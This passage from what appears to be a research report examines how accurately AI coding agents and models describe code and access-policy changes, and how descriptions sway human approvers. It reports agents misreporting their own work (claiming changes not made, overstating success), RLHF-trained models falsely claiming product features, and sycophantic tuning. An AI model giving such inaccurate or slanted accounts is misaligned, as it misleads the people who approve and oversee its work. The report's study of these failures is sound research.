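Two annotators then sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong into eight types. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text. Claims of changes not made accounted for 74.0% of Copilot's cases. Leaving out significant changes was the main problem for Cursor and Devin, and also in refactoring, which reorganises code without meaning to change what it does.

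### Why 1.7% is probably too low

Gong and colleagues tested their formula on 600 requests they had labelled by hand. It flagged 54.8% of the misaligned descriptions, and 74.2% of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned. These rates fit a sample with 42 misaligned descriptions, where the formula flagged 23, missed 19, and wrongly flagged eight others.

If the same rates held for the whole collection, it would contain about 550 misaligned descriptions, or 2.4%. But the labelled sample had about three times the collection's share of flagged requests, which makes the formula look better at finding errors than it is. In the sample, 19 of the 569 requests that the formula passed were misaligned. If the same share of passed requests were misaligned across the collection, the total would rise to about 1,060, or 4.6%. That is probably too high, because the team picked the sample to cover the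 full range of scores and most requests score well. Both estimates are rough and leave out partly wrong descriptions, which the team counted as correct for this purpose.

The formula also measures little of a description's meaning. If a description claims new tests but no test file has changed, a request with full marks on the other two parts scores 0.6, just below the threshold. If the description instead says that a test covers refunds up to $100 when it covers only refunds up to $10, the request can score the maximum of 1, because the file type, length and task label are all in order. Gong and colleagues tried a language model that compares the two texts as vectors, but it flagged 60% of all requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct.

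### Did reviewers notice the false descriptions?

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of flagged requests and 80.0% of the rest. Much of the gap comes from Copilot, which made 234 of the 406 flagged requests and had only eight of them accepted. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%, which is weaker evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions. For Cursor, Devin and Claude Code individually, the difference was not statistically significant.

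Some of Copilot's flagged requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer who closes an empty request may not have noticed a false description. Flagged requests received fewer comments on average than others (0.37 against 0.64), so there is no sign that reviewers argued about the text. The link between flagging and acceptance is a correlation, though it remained after the team accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

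Flagged requests that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for the others. The average for flagged requests covers only 115 cases. It falls to about 34 hours in the paper's breakdown by agent, which omits three of those requests, so a few very slow cases account for much of the delay.

A merge also doesn't prove that anyone compared the description with the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of 33,596 agent requests from the same collection. People took part in reviewing 15.9% of the requests, and over a quarter of their comments were instructions to an AI agent. People's own requests often go unreviewed too. In projects that had requests from both agents and people, 28.92% of the agents' requests and 34.52% of the people's had no review.

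### What hand checks find

Researchers who read the descriptions closely report much higher error rates. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) examined commit messages, the short notes attached to each saved step of a change. Three small models trained for the task each wrote 268 messages, and between 14.2% and 21.6% of them were wrong. One message said that a change fixed recovery "for protocol version 3", but the code applied to versions below 3. A formula based on file types would miss this error. In an access policy, a similar mistake would name the wrong group of people. The models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products.

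In the most recent hand check, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports, the messages in which an agent tells a developer what it has done, with records of the agents' actions (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*). They found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more such claims in 100 of those.

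The 37.24% and the 1.7% are compatible because the two studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted a report if it contained at least one unsupported claim, while Gong and colleagues counted a description only if their formula rated it as inconsistent with the code overall. Work reports also include claims about more than the edit, such as that a problem is solved or a test has passed. In a separate set of 339 claims, most of which agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. The developers in Yang and colleagues' study had chosen to publish their sessions, and Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all agents.

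Several of their cases resemble the errors that interacting rules cause. One agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious finding. But the search page still requested 100 results, which overrode the new default. The agent described the edited line correctly but was wrong about how the system would behave, much like the paraphrase in which gold customers get a refund that a deny rule blocks.

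Newer agents may still describe their work inaccurately. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions up to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, even as the overall rate of such episodes fell. These figures exclude errors that nobody noticed.

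### Agents compared with people

Two studies compared agents' descriptions with those of human developers. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) examined 24,014 merged pull requests from agents and 5,081 from people. The agents' descriptions were, on average, more similar to the diffs on each of four measures. The averages were 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people on a measure that represents both texts as vectors, and 0.83 and 0.78 on another measure.

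Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' commit messages matched the code better than people's did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. For descriptions of entire pull requests, people scored slightly higher than agents, at 0.88 against 0.86. Pham and Ghaleb advise the makers of agents to train models to reason about the full set of changes, rather than just combine commit messages. Someone approving a policy change also needs a description that covers the full set of changes.

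The differences are small, and neither study measured whether the descriptions were true. Pham and Ghaleb's score for whole requests compares the description with the commit messages, so an error in both can raise the score. Their score for single steps compares each message with one that another model wrote from the diff. Ogenrwot and Businge used the diff, but similarity scores can miss a single wrong condition here, just as they can in explanations of policies. They also left out unmerged requests, which contained most of the descriptions that Gong and colleagues flagged.

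The agents also had an easier job. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, the typical agent request had one commit and touched three files, while the typical human request had two commits and touched four. The studies give no reason to think that agents describe code worse than people do, but they cannot show how often either group's descriptions are wrong. Their data end in July 2025, before the current agents were released.

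### How a correct description goes out of date

All these studies compare a description with the code it was written for. A correct description can also become false later, which this report calls drift. It happens when someone edits the rule without updating the description, or when the rule stays the same but something it refers to changes.

Programmers know that comments, the notes they leave in code for later readers, can stop matching the code. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) searched comments in the Linux operating system kernel for mentions of functions (named blocks of code) that no longer exist. Their software flagged 869 of 83,241 function mentions, or 1.0%, as out of date. They checked 200 of the flagged mentions by hand, and 178 were out of date. They also checked 200 mentions that the software had passed and found two that were out of date,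 which suggests that it misses about as many as it finds.

One comment, written in January 2010, refers to a function that a developer removed that April. The comment was still there in version 6.18, more than 15 years later, next to a line of code that could no longer run. Such errors last partly because the person who changes a function often has no reason to open the file with the comment. Of the references that the team could trace, 60.5% pointed to a function in a different file.

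The 1.0% figure includes only names that have disappeared. Comments also become false when a function keeps its name but behaves differently, and the search could not find those comments. This case is more worrying in access policies, because groups and labels usually keep their names when their contents change. At the hospital, contractors can read and export records in ward A only. If the hospital merges ward B into ward A, contractors gain access to ward B's records, even though nobody has edited a rule and the description "ward A only" still matches the policy word for word.

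The provider of a policy system can cause the same kind of drift. AWS writes and maintains some policies that customers attach to users, groups and roles. When AWS changes the permissions in one of these policies, the change applies everywhere the policy is attached. A customer's earlier approval of "attach this policy" can then cover permissions that were not in the policy at the time.

In 2026 Microsoft changed the effect of Conditional Access policies that its customers had written. The change affected policies that cover all resources but exclude at least one. Krishnamurthy (2026) explained in *Upcoming Conditional Access change* that these policies would start applying to sign-ins where an application asks only for basic permissions, such as access to the user's profile, which they had not covered before. The rollout began on 15 June, and Microsoft told affected customers that it was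 complete in a notice of 6 July, *Conditional Access enforcement update for policies with resource exclusions* (2026).

Microsoft illustrates the change with a policy that requires a second proof of identity from all users for all resources, except Exchange Online and one web application. A natural description would be "Everyone needs a second proof of identity, except in Exchange Online and the excluded application." Before the change, this was false for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing code, because people could sign in to it without the second proof. They now need one, although the policy's text is the same. But the description is now wrong about the excluded application, which triggers the check if it asks only for certain basic directory permissions.

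Microsoft announced the change months ahead and let customers keep the old behaviour, but it applied the new one to anyone who did nothing. Most applications ask for more than the basic permissions and were unaffected, but the effect on some customers was serious. One administrator wrote under Krishnamurthy's announcement that their company had tens of thousands of shop-floor workers who had no way to give a second proof.

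Tying an approval to an exact version of the rule (discussed in a later section) would reveal the merged wards or Microsoft's change only if that version also included the definitions and the engine's behaviour. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether a description still holds. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a judgement about code can remain valid after a substantial change if the evidence for it still applies. The reliable way to check a description of a policy is to work out the policy's effect again.

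### What carries over to policy changes

The most common error in pull request descriptions, claiming changes that the agent never made, is probably rarer in policy descriptions. Some of these errors seem to come from unfinished work, and a rule engine that validates each proposal can reject an empty one. Understated scope is more likely to occur in policy descriptions too, since a model can overlook the nurses' exports as easily as a changed file. Policy descriptions can also make unsupported claims of success, such as "this closes the gap in contractor access".

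Policies are usually shorter than code, and software can often compute their exact effect, which is impossible for programs in general. A checker can therefore compare a policy description with the actual set of changed outcomes, whereas Gong and colleagues had to rely on file types and length.

On the other hand, a single wrong word can do more damage in a policy than in code. Confusing "version 3" with "below version 3" may affect one recovery routine in a program, whereas writing "under $500" instead of "over $500" reverses who gets a refund. Mistakes in code also tend to get noticed. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent assured a user that a plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. A policy that gives contractors too much access may go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to complain.

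Software reviewers can also fall back on reading the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written requests than for human-written ones. When asked what would be enough to approve a request, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through critical cases if AI had written it, compared with 28.5% if a human had. These are self-reports, and Duma and colleagues' figures suggest that practice is often laxer. But an approver who cannot read the policy language cannot check the change directly, and can reason through critical cases only if the description or some other tool supplies them.

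## Can an accurate description still push the approver towards yes?

Framing can sway the reader even when a description states every change correctly, through its order, emphasis, tone and the reasons it gives. This differs from a false statement, which makes the description unsound, and an omission, which makes it incomplete.

Software that has computed the effect of a change can in principle check a description for false statements and omissions, but a description that passes can still push the approver towards yes.

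Omission and framing can be hard to tell apart. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) uses the word "paltering" for true statements meant to mislead, such as a sales pitch that mentions a fund's strong returns but not its high risks. In a policy description, leaving out a change in who can do what is omission, while leaving out a risk that follows from a stated change is framing.

### Two faithful descriptions of one change

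Suppose the person who proposed the hospital's change said it would speed up patient transfers. Both descriptions below state the same 12 newly allowed requests, and both say that nobody loses access. The first one reassures:

> To speed up patient transfers, this update brings nurses' and doctors' export rights into line with the access they already have to read records in all five wards. Contractors get access to just one ward, A, where they can read and export records. Nobody loses any access.

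The second one warns:

> Contractors, who currently have no access to patient records, will be able to read and export those in ward A. Every nurse and doctor will be able to export patient records from all five wards, which none of them can do today. The hospital's access rules do not protect exported copies. Nobody loses any access.

| Device | Reassuring version | Warning version |
|---|---|---|
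| Order | the purpose comes before any effect | the contractors' new access comes first |
| Grouping | ten new exports appear as one adjustment | "every nurse and every doctor" |
| Comparison | what staff can already do | what staff cannot do today |
| Euphemism | "brings into line" | none |
| Consequences | a benefit | a risk |

Someone who reads the first version may think the change is routine, while someone who reads the second may fear it will cause a data leak. The second version's warning can also do harm if it leads the approver to reject a change that patients need. No version is perfectly neutral, because any text has to put something first.

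The phrase about patient transfers also can't be checked against the rules. A solver can confirm that doctors will be able to export records from ward C, but it can't determine whether transfers will get faster, because the rules don't state purposes.

### How often models change the framing

Models often change the tone of a text when they summarise it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The labels differed in 21.86% of cases on average. For reviews, the rate was 34.5% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and between 14.5% and 16.0% for the other three models. For interviews, it was between 21.9% and 26.2% for all four.

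The models seldom wrote a positive summary of a text that was not already positive. In interviews, the commonest shift was from negative to neutral, which softens the text, followed by neutral to negative. In reviews, it was from positive to neutral. A formal rule has no tone of its own, so the shift from neutral to positive matters most for policy descriptions, and it occurred in only 1.6% to 2.9% of summaries. (The rate among neutral sources must have been higher, since these are shares of all summaries.)

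Alessa and colleagues also found that 5.94% of summaries gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the source. The order of Cedar's rules doesn't affect its decisions, but a model with this bias might emphasise whichever rule comes first. The study tested only small or old models, and some of the differences may be GPT-4o-mini's labelling mistakes. No readers took part, so the effect on people is an assumption drawn from earlier psychology.

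Newer models change tone even when they only edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, each with an expert's comments. It compares the students' own revisions with those by GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students typically changed the density of emotional words by less than 5%. The models used 37% to 54% more positive words, 17% to 53% more words associated with trust, and 24% to 38% more negative words. Even when told to make minimal edits, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives.

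One edit changed more than the tone. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of the cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison.

In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no model. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so some of this difference may come from which people chose to rely on it heavily.

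In both studies, models altered framing without being asked to. The summaries shifted in both directions, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models' edits moved the essays in a common direction, towards support for self-driving cars. A model that slanted its description of a proposed rule change towards support in the same way would make the change sound better than it is. Nobody appears to have tested whether models do this.

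### How far AI text moves people

AI can be quite persuasive in a long written argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The models moved them about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, four of them world champions. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a professional fundraiser.

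The models seem to be more persuasive because they say more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A model held to human message lengths and typing speeds made about 12, and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up. A short description gives a model less room to make many claims, but adding a list of benefits would still make it more persuasive.

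Hidden persuasion had a much smaller effect than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 21 points.

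An approver usually reads a fixed text rather than having a conversation, but fixed texts can persuade too. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, Hedrih (2026) reports an experiment in which policy messages moved more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that tailored messages or interactive conversations persuade much better than one generic message. But all of these texts argued for a position, and a description that only leans one way would probably have a smaller effect.

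Approving a rule differs from holding a political opinion in ways that affect how much persuasion matters. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world. One likely reason, according to Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. An approver, however, has to read the approval page as part of the job. Effects on opinion also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later. Fading helps little here, because the approver decides within minutes and the rule stays in force.

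On the other hand, an approver is responsible for the result and may know the system well. They may also have a list of affected users to check the text against, which people don't have when forming an opinion on tax. And if an approver already accepts nearly everything, wording can't raise the approval rate much. A later section covers approval fatigue.

It would also be a mistake to estimate extra approvals from the number of points by which opinion shifts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

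### Do explanations make people accept wrong recommendations?

Experiments on AI advice resemble the approver's task more closely, because participants accept or reject a recommendation that is either right or wrong. In several of these experiments, an explanation made people more willing to accept the advice but no better at judging it.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with no explanation. The somewhat persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme one seemed to deter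 people. Accuracy did not change in any group. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

The plainest explanation raised agreement the most, so removing persuasive language from the prose may not solve the problem.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose a task that participants could not easily check. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems, half of which the model had got wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

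| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Presenting the case both for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise in acceptance from 54.2% to 58.0% is a difference of about four judgements and could easily be chance. The figures also only loosely support the paper's warning about persuasive explanations, because the one-sided case raised acceptance of correct answers much more than of wrong ones.

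A third experiment supports the same conclusion as Marusich's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

Explanations can help, though. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. When people saw a model's explanation as well as its answer, their overall accuracy was 72.5%, up from 48.5% with the answer alone. They agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers, up from 62.5%. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%, but still missed more than half of the errors.

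The most likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text and see where it fails. Palod's participants had no way to do this. This is an inference from two quite different studies, but it suggests that the same explanation could help an approver who also sees the exact effect of a change and mislead one who sees only prose.

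### Where would a push come from?

The model that describes a change often had no part in choosing it, and gains nothing if the approver says yes. A consistent push towards yes would have to come from the model's instructions, its training, or how its maker tunes the product.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of instructions to the model. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o received the same facts each time and only the closing instruction changed, yet the texts scored differently on measures of persuasive language. Liang and colleagues found that prompts casting a model as an agent serving someone else's interests increased every kind of misleading language they studied, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading with true statements). A model scored their texts, and the human raters who checked it often disagreed with one another, so the exact rates are uncertain.

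LANTERN, the policy tool described earlier, already uses such an instruction. Its prompt tells Gemini to end on the policy's benefits, so the resulting text will contain praise whether the policy is good or bad. It is unknown whether that praise has ever changed a manager's decision.

Training can also teach a model to please its readers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model produce more of what people rate highly. Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models trained this way for customer satisfaction in a simulated shop. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, it made the claim in 20.9% of cases before and 84.5% after. Its internal estimates of what was true changed much less than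 its claims did.

In a milder case involving a real product, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update aimed to please users and validated their doubts and impulses. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its main signal.

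The best-known experiment on this question provides much weaker evidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that after RLHF people accepted 65.1% of a model's wrong answers about a story, up from 41.0%, although the model had become no more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained on such examples can learn to sound right but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. In the one setup they reran, with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose to more than 70% and the problem disappeared.

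The three critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also distinguish ratings by paid annotators from ratings by a product's own users, and say that users' ratings have caused trouble in practice. An approver's click is closer to a user's rating, since it comes from someone busy with other things.

There is no direct evidence that vendors tune their descriptions of rule changes to raise approval rates. No vendor appears to have said that it does this, so the concern rests on inference. But it could happen without bad intentions. A company might reasonably count accepted suggestions as a measure of quality, test two styles of description, and keep the one that gets more suggestions accepted.

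An invented example shows what could go wrong. Out of 100 proposed changes, 90 are good and 10 are bad.

| Style | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Total approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85 | 3 | 88 | 92 |
| Reassuring | 89 | 8 | 97 | 91 |

The reassuring style gets more approvals, 97 against 88, but approvers make one fewer right decision with it and let through five more bad changes, each of which might expose patients' records.

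Tuning a model to readers' satisfaction could have the same result. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants rated the one-sided case as helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the case for and against, but readers who saw the one-sided case accepted more wrong answers.

### Should the description include reasons at all?

Reasons can sway an approver, but nobody can approve a change sensibly without knowing what it is for. If a designer removed the reasons and showed only the effects, the hospital's approver could learn from a list of 12 newly allowed requests that nurses will be able to export records from ward C, but not whether anyone needs them to.

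Stated reasons also help the approver spot mistakes. If the stated purpose is to let contractors audit ward A, the ten new exports by nurses and doctors look out of place, and the approver has grounds to send the proposal back. An approver who saw only the list might assume that all 12 changes were part of the plan. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. On that account, giving a reason is legitimate unless it is presented as part of a neutral description.

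The usual reply is to keep the reasons but show them separately, under the name of whoever proposed the change, and have the describing model report only the effects. An approver who reads "Dr Patel's team says this will speed up transfers" can see that the claim comes from an interested party and question the team about it, whereas "To speed up transfers, this update..." presents the same claim as unattributed background.

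Research on political chatbots gives this idea some support. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people beforehand that a chatbot was meant to persuade them and showing them its exact instructions reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested, by at least 2 points each. A bare label did little. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that a warning about a chatbot's bias also weakened its influence. The "AI-generated" label in Hedrih's report, by contrast, made no difference. If these findings carry over to approvals, the page should show the approver who wants the change and why, since a note that a model wrote the text would achieve very little.

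Attribution that warns readers about motives can make them discount good reasons along with bad ones. None of these experiments measured whether people became better at telling the two apart. Presenting the case for and against did improve people's ability to do so in Palod's small study, but a model told to find objections to every routine change will produce some weak ones, and approvers may learn to skip the objections.

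Separating the description of a change's effects from the reasons for it is also harder when a model proposes the change. Microsoft's Conditional Access agent suggests the change, describes it and summarises its reasons, so even if the description and the reasons appeared in separate boxes, both would come from the same source. A second model, or a program with no language model, could describe the effects instead. A person would still need to take responsibility for the reasons so that the approver has someone to question.

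## How well do people judge rules from the text they are shown?

An approver who doubts a model's description could read the rule itself or ask for a plain English version. In experiments, people have often judged formal rules poorly, whether they read the rules themselves or plain English versions. They did better when software showed them what the rules would do.

### Can people tell what a rule permits?

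In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules limited how the blue team could move across a grid and were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements about how something changes over time, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps". Blue won by bringing the flag home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every route the rules allowed would win.

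An approver's task is similar, because a single wrongly allowed request can make a policy unacceptable, just as a single losing route made a set of rules invalid.

Each person judged 30 cases, picked at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. They could answer that the rules guarantee a win, that they allow a loss, or that no route can satisfy them. The rules appeared as the original formula, as English text or as a decision tree. The English text replaced every symbol with words, gave each condition its own line and indented the nested ones.

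On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text.

People were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one way to win. An approver could make the same mistake by checking that a new policy lets a contractor open a ward A record, without checking what else it allows.

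Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. People who knew more about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored somewhat higher. But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

### Why an English version of the rule may not be enough

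The English text removed the unfamiliar symbols, but accuracy did not measurably improve. The harder part was probably working out what the conditions allow when they all apply at once. The hospital's new policy poses the same problem in plain English: "Allow everyone to do anything in any ward. Deny contractors everything in every ward except A." A reader has to work out that nurses, whom the text never mentions, will be able to export records.

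This counts against literal renderings of a rule. The experiment did not test text that spells out a rule's consequences, such as "Nurses and doctors can now export records." With only 62 participants, it may also have missed a small benefit from English.

The game was new to every participant, whereas an administrator may know the wards and staff well. Participants earned 67 cents for each right answer, a much weaker incentive than the consequences of approving a bad policy. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to people who check real robots, but they object to the common claim that formal rules are easy for people to interpret. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

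### Familiar words with formal meanings

Even people with training misread formal rules. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how students and researchers understand linear temporal logic, a related notation. When translating formulas into English, students got 23% to 24% of answers wrong and researchers got 15% wrong. When translating English into formulas, students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%.

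The students made these errors even though their version of the logic used words such as "always" and "until" in place of symbols. In this logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but about half of one class of 57 and nine of 11 students in a later group missed this. Some people also believed that x must stop once y happens, which the formula does not require.

In everyday English, "x until y" encourages people to think that x must stop once y happens. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", which suggests that the motor then switches off. But "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" does not suggest that the robot has to leave at that moment.

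A description of a policy could mislead in the same way. An approver who reads "Contractors have access to ward A until the audit ends" will expect the access to stop when the audit ends. In temporal logic, "until" requires access up to that point but doesn't require it to stop then. This error may be uncommon, since many access policies have few conditions about time, but "unless" and "only" also have to match a formal meaning exactly.

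Knowledge of the subject can also interfere with judging rules. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned real things. An administrator's knowledge of the hospital could therefore hinder their review as well as help it. For example, someone who knows that contractors never export records may overlook a rule that allows them to.

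### Do practice and examples help?

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Fifty-five people completed a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid. A control group just read the rules. The other participants had to draw three winning routes before calling the rules valid, or one losing route before calling them invalid. Some of them were also told whether each route obeyed the rules.

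Average accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% among people who drew routes without feedback and 67% among those who drew them with feedback. The differences were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to 36 to 40 minutes. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the results are not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study, which offered three answers. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

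The groups had fewer than 20 people each and practised for a single session, so longer training might still help. The exercise was also a flawed check, because finding three winning routes does not show that there is no losing one. One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. An approver could ask how a dishonest contractor would use the new rule.

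Software can search for revealing cases in place of a person. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents Pick, a tool for choosing between several formal versions of the same English request. Pick finds concrete cases that the versions treat differently and asks the person to accept or reject each one. For an access policy, a case is an access request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade an assignment. Pick then eliminates the versions that do not fit the person's answers.

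The team tested Pick on 150 crowdworkers with programming experience, in three groups of 50. Everyone received prose descriptions of three short access policies, each with four candidate policies, only one of which was correct. One group chose by reading the candidates. The other two groups judged requests, one with the candidates on the screen and one without.

| Policy | Read the candidates | Judged requests, candidates visible | Judged requests, candidates hidden |
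|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

For the accounting policy, both groups that judged requests did significantly better than the readers. For the grading policy, only the group that could also see the candidates did significantly better, and for the technology policy, neither group did.

Fewer than half of the readers picked the policy that matched the prose, even though the policies were textbook exercises, much shorter than many real ones. That is a reason for caution about screens that show a rule beside its English source, as AWS's do for Dogwood. Professional administrators might do better than crowdworkers, but they would also face longer policies.

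Judging requests also seemed to lead to safer mistakes. People who judged requests were two to four times as likely as readers to eliminate every candidate and end up with no policy. Readers were more likely to end up with a wrong policy that resembled the right one. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test whether the difference was significant.

In a separate test on temporal logic, crowdworkers who judged examples got 56% of the problems right. In earlier studies, trained people got 43% and 44% of the same problems right, but they had to write the formulas themselves, which is harder than choosing between ready-made ones.

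### What a computed summary adds

Unlike a set of examples, a computed summary covers everything a policy allows. Vatsa and colleagues, whose tests of models' policy explanations appear in an earlier section, built PolicySummarizer, which produces such a summary as a pattern of resource names (a later section explains how). For the musician's storage policy, the pattern is `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, which covers the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another.

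The user study had 41 participants, who were graduate students and current or former software engineers. On average, they rated their experience with AWS's access policies at about 3 out of 5. They answered questions about two scenarios, first from the raw policy text and then with the computed summary.

In the audit scenario, several narrow rules distracted from a broad one that allowed access to all the storage areas. In the change scenario, participants compared an old policy with a new one and listed which paths had become accessible and which had become inaccessible.

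| Question | Correct from raw text | Correct with summary |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow in full? | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| Name one accessible path outside the reports area | 70.7% | 85.4% |
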